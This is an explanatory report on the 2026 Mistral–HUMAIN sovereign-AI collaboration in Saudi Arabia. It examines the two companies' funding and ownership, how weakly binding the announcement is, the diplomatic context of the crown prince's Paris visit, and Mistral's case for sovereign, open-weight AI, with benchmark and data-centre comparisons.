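# The Mistral and HUMAIN Collaboration on Sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia

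## The two companies and the basic terms

On 24 August 2026, the French AI developer Mistral and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN announced that they would work together on data centres, on new AI models and on bringing AI systems to customers in Saudi Arabia and the surrounding region. In their joint announcement, they put the collaboration "in the hundreds of millions of Euros" and presented it as an answer to demand for sovereign AI, by which they mean AI that leaves the customer in control of its data, intelligence, compute and operations.

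Mistral was then a little over three years old and had grown through private investment. HUMAIN was fifteen months old and belonged to the Saudi state's main investment fund.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Later that year the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. It has kept releasing downloadable models, though Nolan (2026) notes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that they have generally trailed the top American systems.

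Mistral markets mainly to companies and public bodies. It sells access to its models, software for adapting them (Forge), an agent for long office and coding tasks (Vibe), consulting, and computing capacity in its own cloud. Mistral said in its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, that it had more than 125 large enterprise customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and operated in 20 countries.

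That announcement came on 8 September, two weeks after the one with HUMAIN. Mistral had raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21.3 billion, including the new money, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). The investors in the round therefore bought about 14% of the company. Samsung Electronics led the round, which also included PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that the continent's largest technology companies need not raise money abroad. A year earlier, Mistral had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-machinery maker ASML, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

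The dates suggest that the HUMAIN deal did not contribute to that jump in valuation. In June, Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, already cited a Bloomberg report of nearly the same terms.

The other investors in the round include Nvidia, whose chips Mistral trains on; the American venture firms a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed; the French public investment bank Bpifrance; and a newcomer, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Neither HUMAIN nor its owners appear on the list that Mistral published. Mistral did not disclose how much each investor holds or give a revenue figure with the round, so readers cannot judge the valuation from the announcement alone.

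Mistral's current flagship model, Mistral Large 4, is newer than the HUMAIN deal. The company opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the model for download on 29 October. In September, its range included two smaller general models (Medium 3.5 and Small 4), a document reader called OCR 4 and a speech generator called Voxtral TTS.

Large 4 scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out programming work in a command-line terminal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, puts its nearest downloadable rival, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, at 40%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which cannot be downloaded, reached 60.9%. Large 4 is strongest at coding, and broader assessments are less favorable. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) places it behind the best open Chinese models, and Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk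 on the Scales*, calls it mid-pack. Mensch told French radio on 8 October that Mistral was only a few months from catching the American companies, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). A chief executive's forecast in launch week deserves some skepticism, and twenty points on Terminal-Bench is a large gap to close in a few months, although Large 4 did gain thirteen points there in three weeks.

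### HUMAIN

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He chairs the company, and Tareq Amin is its chief executive. The launch came in the same week as President Trump's visit to the kingdom. OMalia (2025) emailed the press release to a contact who was preparing for the trip. The email, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, is now in the US government's register of foreign agents.

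By October 2025, PIF had moved the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, an older company it wholly owned, into HUMAIN, according to the statement Zawya published.

The company divides its work into four lines. It builds data centres and runs a cloud business that rents out their computing power. It also develops models, chiefly ALLaM, a language model built for Arabic, and makes applications for companies and government bodies. Its largest stated ambition is to have 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030.

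On 28 October 2025, soon after the Mistral deal, PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, signed a term sheet under which Aramco would take a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN, as Argaam's *Aramco to acquire minority stake in HUMAIN, PIF retains majority holding* (2025) reported that day. The term sheet, which outlines the main points of a deal before contracts are drawn up, was expressly non-binding. The two companies announced neither a percentage nor a price, and they still needed final agreements and regulators' approval.

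The deal closed a year later, on 1 November 2026, ten weeks after the announcement with Mistral. Aramco now holds 49% of HUMAIN through a subsidiary, and PIF keeps 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the closing statement, in which the two owners put Aramco's cash contribution during 2026 at about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion), on top of "AI, compute, and digital assets".

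The statement describes the cash as contributions from Aramco to HUMAIN, so the company can spend it. Press reports call the deal an acquisition, which could suggest that Aramco paid PIF for shares. Dividing $2.6 billion by 49% does not give HUMAIN's value, because it leaves out the assets. The owners put no value on these assets and did not itemise them at closing. When the term sheet came out, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed Aramco's AI assets as including its subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq.

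Aramco now owns part of HUMAIN and also expects to be its customer, running AI for its own industrial operations on HUMAIN's infrastructure. It is one of the kingdom's largest potential buyers of computing. The Saudi state still controls HUMAIN.

### The technical terms: a bank that wants an Arabic assistant

Suppose a bank in Riyadh wants an assistant that answers customers' questions in Arabic about card fees or late transfers. Banking is a regulated industry, where the law limits how firms handle data and systems, so the bank has to know what the assistant's components are and where each one is located.

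The collaboration centres on a language model. A language model stores what it has learned, for example about Arabic grammar or bank charges, in a very long list of numbers called weights. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion of them. The software that does arithmetic with the weights is small and fairly standard, so anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Mistral offers a compressed version that stores most weights in four bits each. It takes up somewhat over half a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

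Many developers never share the weights, so the bank would have to send each customer's question to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for download, and the bank can install them on machines it chooses.

Open models come with a licence, which may not allow every use for free. Mistral's *Modified MIT License*, which carries a 2025 notice, grants no rights to any company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Any sizeable bank exceeds that limit and would need separate (presumably paid) terms with Mistral. The licence for Large 4 is more permissive. KIberblick summarises it as free until the user sells hosting of the model, so the bank could run its own assistant without paying. But if HUMAIN's cloud business wanted to host Large 4 and charge the bank for access, it would probably need Mistral's agreement.

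Training is the process that sets the weights. The model starts with mostly random numbers and tries to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages. Later stages of training start from weights that are already good. Mistral spent three extra weeks between the preview and the October release on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. This raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28% to 41%.

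A bank that wanted a customer assistant would instead take finished weights and train them a little further on its own material, such as past conversations with customers, product terms and the central bank's rules, in the Arabic its customers write. Adapting a model in this way to a country's language, dialects, rules and uses is called localization. It produces a new set of weights that may contain traces of the bank's records, which is one reason for the bank to care who keeps the file.

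Inference is the computation a trained model does each time a customer asks it something. The weights stay fixed, and the machine computes the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Large 4 reduces this computation with a design called mixture of experts. According to Maier, each token uses 4 of 128 specialised blocks, plus one block that is always in use, so about 49 billion weights are active at a time, or one in twenty. The rest must still be held in memory because the next token may need them. Even so, the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's recent B200 or B300 chips.

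Comparing four chips with 3,800 slightly understates the computing that inference needs, because training ends, while inference continues for as long as the assistant is in service and grows with the number of users. A bank with millions of customers would need many such sets of four. Inference is also the stage that processes a customer's name and account number, so customer data goes wherever inference runs.

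Compute means the chips and data centres that do both jobs. The industry measures it by electrical power, because power usually limits how many chips a site can hold. The unit is the megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was trained on a 10-megawatt cluster in France. If the cluster's 3,800 processors account for all 10 megawatts, each uses about 2.6 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. By the same rough estimate, the bank's four chips need about 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens. HUMAIN's target of 3 gigawatts equals 300 clusters of the size that trained Large 4.

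### What each company lacks

Those numbers show fairly clearly why the two companies suit each other. Mistral can build a large general model and already sells to banks and manufacturers, but it is short of compute for a developer that wants to catch up with the American leaders. Stock praised the model's efficiency by describing the French cluster as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral trained Large 4 entirely in European data centres, which are of limited help to a Saudi customer who wants everything to stay in the kingdom.

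HUMAIN has state money, a mandate to build, knowledge of the local market and, in Aramco, an owner that intends to use what it builds. It does not have a general model comparable to Mistral's. The 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM is about a thirtieth the size of Large 4. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap that wide usually affects performance on difficult tasks. HUMAIN's advantage in compute is still largely prospective, since the 3 gigawatts are a target for 2030.

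## What was announced and how binding it is

The joint announcement consists of three paragraphs and a disclaimer. The first paragraph contains everything the companies undertake to do, in four clauses whose verbs differ in strength.

| Subject | Verb used | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and localizing advanced models, starting with areas that include cybersecurity and voice | The companies "will pursue" this | How many models and of what size, who trains them, who pays, who owns the resulting weights, any date |
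| Frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic | The companies "plan to develop" them | Whether these are new models or versions of Mistral's existing ones, where training would happen, any measure of "strongly", any date |
| HUMAIN's data centres | Mistral "will explore using" them | Site, megawatts, type of chip, price, starting date, whether for training or inference |
| Joint sales to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia | The companies "plan to develop" a joint strategy | Products, first customers, division of revenue, whether either company may sell with someone else |

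The firmest wording here is "will pursue," which commits the two companies only to making an effort. They could work on a voice model for a year, drop it, and still have kept their word. The plan for frontier models (models near the best general capability available at the time) is more ambitious and more loosely worded. Joint sales are even further off, because the companies only plan to develop a strategy and would then have to win customers.

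The data centre clause is the weakest. Mistral could inspect a site, reject it as too expensive, and still have done everything it announced. HUMAIN does not commit to reserving any capacity. This is a little surprising, because Mistral's website presents the deal mainly as a matter of compute, listing it among several recent steps to increase "access to local infrastructure capacity". The others are an expanded partnership with Microsoft and a scheme that pools customers' long-term commitments so that new computing capacity gets built in Europe.

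In the other two paragraphs, the companies explain what they mean by sovereign AI and why customers want it. They mostly describe what such AI "can" do, which commits nobody to anything. They also say that the collaboration "will support long-term AI innovation, performance, cost control, and operational sovereignty", but it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

The disclaimer warns that results may differ because of risks, uncertainties and "subsequent commercial agreements". Such warnings are routine in press releases, but the mention of later agreements suggests that on 24 August the two companies still had at least some commercial terms to negotiate, and that those terms could differ from the announcement. The copy on Mistral's website frees both companies from any duty to update their statements, while the copy that HUMAIN (2026) sent out through PR Newswire frees only HUMAIN,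 though this difference is probably insignificant.

### "Hundreds of millions of Euros"

The announcement contains only one figure: "This represents a collaboration in the hundreds of millions of Euros." The companies do not state who would pay whom, for what, or over how many years. It is also unclear whether the figure covers the model work alone or the whole collaboration, because the sentence comes after the two clauses on models and before the clauses on data centres and sales.

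The phrase "hundreds of millions of euros" also covers a very wide range. It could mean €200 million over ten years, which is €20 million a year, or €900 million over three years, which is €300 million a year and fifteen times as much. Middle East AI News gave the value in euros in one paragraph and in dollars in another, but that slip matters little given how wide the range is.

The wording allows at least five readings:

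- HUMAIN pays Mistral to build and adapt models, including licences and engineers' time. This fits the position of the sentence, and HUMAIN has state money to spend.
- Mistral pays HUMAIN for computing. In that case the figure cannot be firm, because Mistral has only said that it will explore using the data centres.
- Each company counts what it expects to spend on its own side, perhaps including buildings and staff it would have paid for anyway. No money need pass between them.
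- The figure is a forecast of what Saudi banks, ministries and other customers will spend on the joint products.
- HUMAIN or an affiliate buys shares in Mistral.

A share purchase is the least likely of the five, although there is a precedent. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, records that Sanabil, an investment company that PIF owns, took part in Mistral's Series B funding round of about $640 million. But the companies do not mention shares in the August text, and Mistral did not include HUMAIN or its owners among the investors it named two weeks later.

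The announced figure seems more likely to combine several kinds of spending than to cover only one, and combining them inflates the total. Suppose HUMAIN paid Mistral €200 million for models and Mistral spent €200 million on HUMAIN's computing. The companies could truthfully announce a collaboration worth €400 million, even though the two payments would cancel out. The wording allows for such an arrangement, but there is no evidence that the companies made one.

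### From a statement of intent to a contract

The documents behind business announcements bind the parties to very different degrees. Suppose Mistral wanted 20 MW of capacity in a HUMAIN data centre.

In a **statement of intent**, the companies would say they hope to make such an arrangement. If they never made one, neither would owe the other anything.

A **memorandum of understanding** (MoU) goes a step further by recording in writing, usually with signatures, what the parties intend to work towards. The main commitments are normally not binding, but side terms often are. For example, Mistral and HUMAIN might promise to keep each other's technical data confidential or to negotiate with nobody else for six months.

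In a **framework agreement**, the companies would settle the terms for later orders, such as the price per megawatt and who bears the loss if the power fails. Those terms can be binding even though Mistral has not ordered anything and may never order anything.

A **binding contract** would require Mistral to pay rent for 20 MW of capacity from a fixed date, probably whether or not it used the chips, and HUMAIN to provide that capacity in working order. If either company broke the contract, the other could claim damages in court or arbitration.

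A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is, and courts generally look at what the parties wrote and intended. For example, in January 2026 HUMAIN announced a "Strategic Financing Framework Agreement" of up to $1.2 billion with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state fund, but the financing terms were non-binding, according to Infra's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026). HUMAIN also signed a "partnership agreement" with the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), under which the two will, among other things, "explore partnership and investment opportunities" (MCIT, 2026). DG Trésor translates "MoU" with the French term for "framework agreements".

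On the same day as the Mistral announcement, the Saudi finance ministry and the French export insurer Bpifrance Assurance Export signed what they called a joint statement, which was fairly concrete despite its modest title. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Announces a Joint Statement with Bpifrance Assurance Export* (2026) names each side's signatory and gives the purpose, a credit line with an initial amount of up to $5 billion.

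In content, the Mistral and HUMAIN announcement is a statement of intent with a price range. The companies mention no signature, signatory or duration. Mistral gives such details when it has them. When it and the French electricity company EDF announced a partnership in May, EDF (2026) reported that the two had signed for five years, that EDF would keep ownership of its data, and that the data would be stored in a sovereign cloud or EDF's own data centres.

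The companies may well have signed something they did not publish. A figure in the hundreds of millions suggests that someone had at least drawn up a budget, and an MoU would be the natural document to sign at that stage. A binding contract for one part, such as a first voice model, is also possible. But a company with a signed order of that size usually has good reason to mention it, especially when it is about to close a funding round, as Mistral was. ActuIA had already remarked in May, in *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, that few concrete contracts backed Mistral's industrial partnerships.

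### The crown prince in Paris

The announcement coincided with a state visit to France on 23 and 24 August by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs HUMAIN. On the second day, he and President Emmanuel Macron led the first meeting of a Franco-Saudi Strategic Partnership Council, and the Saudi investment minister, Fahad Al-Saif, chaired an investment roundtable in Paris, according to Arab News' *French investment in Kingdom worth $19b expands into AI, digital infrastructure, culture* (2026). One of the roundtable's four themes was AI and digital infrastructure. Middle East AI News places the Mistral announcement at this meeting and lists HUMAIN's chief executive in the Saudi delegation.

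Both governments had reasons to want agreements they could announce. *Saudi diversification drive on display in France as US reach shows limits* (Touitou, 2026) describes Saudi Arabia's search for partners besides the United States after the American and Israeli war on Iran began in February. Yasmine Farouk of the International Crisis Group told Touitou that the war had accelerated this search, and that Saudi Arabia wanted a powerful partner able to differ from Washington without breaking with it. Camille Lons of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that France wanted to depend less on the United Arab Emirates, its main ally in the Gulf. Mistral had likewise worked with an Emirati partner before turning to Saudi Arabia, having signed a partnership with the Abu Dhabi company G42 in May 2025.

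Mistral and the Saudi government were in contact before the war, however. In July 2025 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Mistral's Arthur Mensch in Paris to discuss work on open-source language models, according to the Saudi Gazette (2025). The visit therefore probably explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains why the deal was made.

The two governments welcomed "21 agreements and memoranda of understanding" from the roundtable. It is unclear whether the Mistral deal is one of them. The Saudi Ministry of Investment's *HRH the Crown Prince, French President Attend Saudi-French Investment Roundtable Meeting* (2026) gives the total and the sectors, including AI, but not the companies. The governments' joint statement, reproduced in Al Riyadh Daily's *Joint Statement Issued at the Conclusion of HRH the Crown Prince's Visit* (2026), mentions neither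 Mistral nor HUMAIN. In it, the governments agreed only to "deepen cooperation" on AI, in a sentence that also covers quantum computing and training.

Ministers also exchanged documents in front of the two leaders at the Élysée Palace. Ajel News' *Saudi crown prince, French president co-chair strategic partnership council in Paris* (2026) lists four of them: an agreement on the heritage region of AlUla, a declaration of intent on defence, an MoU on an entertainment resort in France, and an MoU on AI. The AI MoU is between government ministries and is separate from the Mistral deal. Ajel's list does not include the Mistral deal, but its wording indicates that the list is incomplete. The deal is also missing from the main transactions in MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia and France Sign 21 Agreements Across Energy, AI and Infrastructure*. None of these accounts gives the collaboration an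 official label.

The day's 21 deals varied in how firm they were. Aramco signed purchase contracts for drilling materials and steel pipes with SLB and Vallourec, worth about $3.7 billion according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia and France sign major energy and industry agreements* (2026). These were probably the firmest commercial commitments of the visit, although JPT's *Aramco Inks Deals With SLB, Vallourec, Dassault as It Courts French Investment* calls even that sum a "potential value". Aramco's digital subsidiary signed an MoU with the French software company Dassault Systèmes for possible work on industrial AI. This deal looks the most like Mistral's, except that Aramco Digital identified its document as an MoU.

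Semafor's *MBS’ France visit spotlights growing economic ties* (2026) put the agreements at more than $10 billion. The entertainment resort, at €6 billion or roughly $7 billion, and Aramco's purchases would account for nearly all of that. But the resort agreement is an MoU to explore the idea. The governments' joint statement called the resort an "ambition", with "up to three" main attractions and the money spread over the life of the project. Touitou's later article described it as a six-billion-euro investment to create three theme parks.

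Some reports made the deal between Mistral and HUMAIN sound firmer than the companies' own announcement did. Telecompaper's *Mistral AI and Humain partner to accelerate sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia* says the companies signed a strategic agreement "to build" sovereign AI infrastructure. In the announcement, the companies mention no signature and do not commit to building anything. On infrastructure, they say only that Mistral "will explore using" what HUMAIN has. Middle East AI News quoted that clause correctly but wrote in its analysis that Mistral "gets a route into Gulf data centre capacity" and that HUMAIN gets models "it can adapt and own". Both are reasonable guesses about what each company wants, but the analysis presents them as already obtained.

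MENA Startup Digest's *Mistral and Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN Sign AI Partnership Worth Hundreds of Millions* uses "Sign" in its headline, but the article keeps the word "explore". w.media's *Mistral and HUMAIN collaborate to advance Sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia* also keeps "explore" and follows the companies' wording closely. Semafor was more careful than most and wrote only that HUMAIN had "agreed to cooperate" with Mistral on localizing models. The French release that HUMAIN (2026) put out on 25 August can also mislead, because it carries the newswire's subject tags "Joint Ventures" and "Contracts". The companies announced no joint venture, and the tags only sort news.

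### Since August

No signed contract, joint product, capacity booking or executive statement about the collaboration surfaced between September and early December 2026. The August text on Mistral's web page was unchanged on 10 November.

On 31 August, a week after the Paris announcement, HUMAIN signed a cooperation agreement with the Saudi insurance regulator to support the use of AI in that sector. Insurance is the kind of regulated industry that Mistral and HUMAIN want to sell to together. But the Insurance Authority (2026) says the agreement is for exploring HUMAIN's computing, products and services, so it is not evidence that joint sales have begun.

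In October, HUMAIN announced another 84 MW of computing capacity with Nvidia. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 MW of it is for an unnamed American customer, so the larger part cannot be for Mistral.

The lack of news is only weak evidence that the deal has stalled. Companies often sign supply contracts without announcing them, and a remark at a conference or a notice in Arabic could easily have gone unnoticed. Three months is also a short time for a deal of this kind. Even Aramco and PIF, which both belong to the Saudi state, took a year to go from their non-binding term sheet for HUMAIN to closing.

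## What Mistral means by sovereign AI and how it sells it

In their August announcement, Mistral and HUMAIN define sovereign AI as "AI that keeps data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". The customer is whoever buys the system, whether a ministry, a bank or a car maker. The definition gives no control to the people whose records the system processes, such as a bank's account holders.

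The companies explain the four terms briefly, and the Riyadh bank with its Arabic assistant illustrates them. Control of data means that records stay inside boundaries the customer sets. The companies don't prescribe a location, so the bank could keep its records within its own building, the kingdom or a list of approved clouds. "Intelligence" means the model. The bank would adapt an open-weight model and keep the resulting file, which it could later move to other machines.

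Control of compute means choosing the machines and the country in which training and inference run. The bank does not need to own the chips, and renting a rack in a HUMAIN data centre would qualify. Control of operations covers everything after installation, such as who may use the assistant, who reads its logs and when a new version replaces the old one. The customer, not an outside platform, is also supposed to control the learning loop, the cycle in which records of use help improve the system.

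Two weeks later, Mistral reworded the definition in its funding announcement. It called models "controllable and customizable" instead of "owned", described compute as "private and predictable", and left out the customer's choice of jurisdiction. The changes may mean nothing, since this is marketing copy, but an auditor could hardly certify a system against a definition that changes so easily. Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, describes the computing offer only as "We host it. Or you do." If Mistral hosts it, the customer gives up part of its operations.

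### Three other meanings

Other people use "sovereign AI" for things that overlap with customer control but can come apart from it.

One meaning of sovereign AI is a national AI industry that the state owns or steers, such as HUMAIN. Europe has no equivalent. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, a commentary from Letters from Prometheus, argues that the continent needs a frontier company under its own strategic control and that Mistral is the only candidate.

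Another is data residency, meaning that data stay inside a country's borders. A regulator can check this fairly easily, which may be why people so often treat it as a substitute for the others.

The most demanding meaning of sovereign AI is independence from foreign suppliers. Reply, a consultancy that builds systems on Mistral's models, requires that the machines be located in the European Union, run by European companies and staff, and clearly separated from the reach of non-EU law. A HUMAIN data centre in Saudi Arabia does not meet these requirements because it is outside the EU.

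The table applies all four meanings to some simple cases.

| System | Customer control | State-owned AI industry | Data in the country | Free of foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Riyadh bank runs Mistral Large 4 on its own machines | Yes | No | Yes | No: French model, American chips |
| The same bank sends its questions to ALLaM on HUMAIN's cloud | Little | Yes | Yes | Partly: Saudi model, American chips |
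| A French bank runs the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A French bank uses Mistral's hosted service, set to Europe | Partly | No | In Europe, with exceptions | Partly |
| An Emirati ministry keeps its records in a "data embassy" in France | Possibly | No | No | No |

Mistral lets customers of its hosted service choose between processing in Europe and in the United States, but its own terms allow limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region, according to *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (Mistral, 2026). *Mistral AI*, an entry in the Europe Alternatives software directory, lists Google Cloud in Ireland as the main host for inference. The entry may be out of date, since Mistral has been adding its own capacity. If it is right, a French customer's data was in the EU but on an American company's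 machines.

Data embassies reverse that arrangement by deliberately giving up residency. The records sit abroad, but the country that owns them is supposed to keep legal authority over them, by analogy with a diplomatic mission. France and the United Arab Emirates agreed to explore "Virtual Data Embassies" as part of a wider AI framework, according to Trends MENA's *UAE, France discuss bilateral ties, sign AI cooperation deal*.

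### The argument for it

Mistral does not lay out its case as a formal argument, but its announcements rely on three premises:

1. A customer that depends on an outside AI platform risks losing access, having its data exposed and paying more.
2. A customer that controls its data, model, compute and operations no longer runs those risks.
3. Open models on local infrastructure give the customer that control.

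The best evidence for the risk of losing access is the US government's decision in June 2026 to pause foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. A month later, Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that the decision had made technological independence more urgent in Europe. Mistral had been warning of a similar loss of access for two years.

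The damage seems to have been limited. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on its index of general ability, with 60 points, but noted that the model was unavailable. The best available model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, so foreign customers could switch to a model nearly as good from the same supplier. But a bank that has spent months testing an assistant on one model cannot switch to another in a few days, and the US government, having paused two models, could pause more. A careful contract with Anthropic would have offered little protection, because the US government made the decision.

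The evidence for the risk of disclosure is much weaker. In its August and September announcements, Mistral cites no case in which an AI platform exposed a corporate customer's records. The risk exists in principle because a hosted model has to process the customer's text in readable form. Mistral's hosted service does this too, so the risk favours self-hosting but gives no particular reason to prefer a French host.

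New models have become more expensive. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the rates for Opus 4.8, for a gain of 5.7% on the index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the next version, Fable 5.1, cost 20% more per task. A bank that was content with Opus 4.8 did not face a higher bill when Fable 5 came out, but it may have to pay more later, when the developer retires Opus 4.8 and the bank has to switch to a newer model. If the bank held a model's weights itself, the developer could not force it to switch by retiring the model.

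So the first premise holds fairly well for access, partly for price and only in principle for disclosure.

### Risks that remain with the customer in control

The second premise is too strong, because controlling the four things doesn't mean controlling what they depend on, most obviously chips. Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*, quotes Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, as saying of American processors, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe", and Saudi Arabia has no equivalent either.

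Mistral could fairly reply that the two kinds of dependence take effect at different speeds. If a platform blocks the bank's account, the assistant stops that day. If Nvidia stops shipping, the chips already installed keep working, and the bank has perhaps a few years before aging hardware and growing demand become serious problems. That extra time is worth paying for, even though it doesn't remove the risk.

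Downloaded models also become outdated. On the current version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26 and Medium 3.5 a score of 5. Mistral was promoting Medium 3.5 in July. A customer that downloaded it then and could get nothing newer would have fallen far behind in three months. Customers control the copy they have, but they depend on Mistral or another developer of open models for the next one.

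A bank that runs its own model is also no longer exposed to the platform's prices, but it must pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Much of that cost is due whether or not anyone uses the assistant.

### Local machines and the customer's own machines

In the third premise, "local" means nearly the same as "under the customer's control". The two are the same when the bank runs the model in its own building. Mistral says most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, but a company's "own" cloud environment is often rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

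They differ when the bank rents from HUMAIN. The bank then depends on an outside platform again, though a Saudi one. HUMAIN could raise its prices or suspend the service, and the state that controls HUMAIN also regulates the bank. A Saudi ministry may want this arrangement. A private bank, or the Saudi branch of a foreign one, might see little difference between depending on HUMAIN and depending on an American provider.

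Open weights do let the bank leave HUMAIN and keep the same model, provided it rents bare machines and installs its own copy. The move might take months, because the bank would still need to find other chips in the kingdom and someone to set them up. A customer of a closed model couldn't take the model with it. This portability seems the strongest part of Mistral's case, and most of the objections to the larger claims don't apply to it.

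A company can use American suppliers and still have sovereign AI. Under their July agreement, Microsoft and Mistral offer Mistral's models on Azure Local, Microsoft software that runs on the customer's premises, including in "fully disconnected environments" (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). An American firm cannot simply switch off a machine it has no connection to, though the customer would still want software updates.

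### The gap in performance

Control is worth less if the model is not good enough for the job, and the models a customer can keep a copy of are weaker than the best ones it can only access as a service. Mistral published the clearest comparison, from tests run by the data company Surge. Graders compared pairs of answers to coding requests without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open models, by 64% to 36% against both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and by 56% to 44% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They preferred Large 4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

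LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) concluded at the preview that Large 4 could not rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and called its running cost its biggest flaw. By Artificial Analysis's measurements, the average cost per task has since fallen from $4.21 for the preview to $2.06 for the released model, and the average time from about 40 minutes to 20.

Large 4's general ability score rose much less, from 25 points to 26. The 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench that Mistral advertised could account for the whole increase, since that benchmark is one of nine in the index. Three weeks of extra training improved Large 4's programming but apparently did little for its other abilities.

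A bank can reasonably argue that an assistant that explains card fees does not need the best model available. A smaller model trained on the bank's own conversations may well outperform a stronger one without that training. The argument is weaker for long tasks that a system carries out alone, because a model that fails slightly more often at each step fails much more often overall.

There is a more awkward comparison for Mistral than the one with closed models. When it launched Large 4, it claimed to have the strongest open-weight model outside China, as Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, shows how much that qualification leaves out:

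| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

The claim no longer holds on this index, even with Chinese models excluded, because of Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. If control comes from holding the weights and choosing the machines they run on, a bank gets just as much control from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 20 points higher. The three premises support open models in general but give no reason to choose Mistral's.

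Mistral partly accepts this. Its platform now hosts GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, under the same regional controls as Mistral's own models. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* points out that sovereignty in this sense depends on where the weights run and under whose law, not on where they came from.

Mistral's other selling points are its engineers, its software for adapting models and the origin of Large 4, which it advertises as trained from scratch in Europe "with clear lineage". A customer that distrusts Chinese models, or whose regulator does, has reason to value that origin. But to explain why a buyer should choose it over a stronger open model, Mistral has to appeal to the supplier's nationality, which its definition of sovereign AI leaves out.

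### Data centres and pooled commitments

Mistral launched its cloud, Mistral Compute, in June 2025 with Nvidia's backing. It borrowed $830 million to equip its data centre south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. That article puts the company's total capacity, including this site, at 44 MW. The Next Web gives 44 MW for the site alone and also reports a 40 MW cluster in another company's building elsewhere in the Paris region.

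The targets are about 200 MW by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Mensch has estimated that a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. At that price, 200 MW would cost about $10 billion, around three times what Mistral raised in September. Mistral also wants to spend part of the money it raised on research.

Mistral introduced European Compute Units on 11 August 2026 to help close the gap. They work as a forward sale of computing capacity. A company that expects to need computing in 2028 normally waits until someone has built it, but data centre developers struggle to borrow until they can show lenders who will pay. Mistral asks several companies to commit now, for about five years and with no early exit. Together, their commitments support a larger project than any one of them could. When the capacity opens, each company's units convert into access that it can use across Mistral's computing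 products as its needs change.

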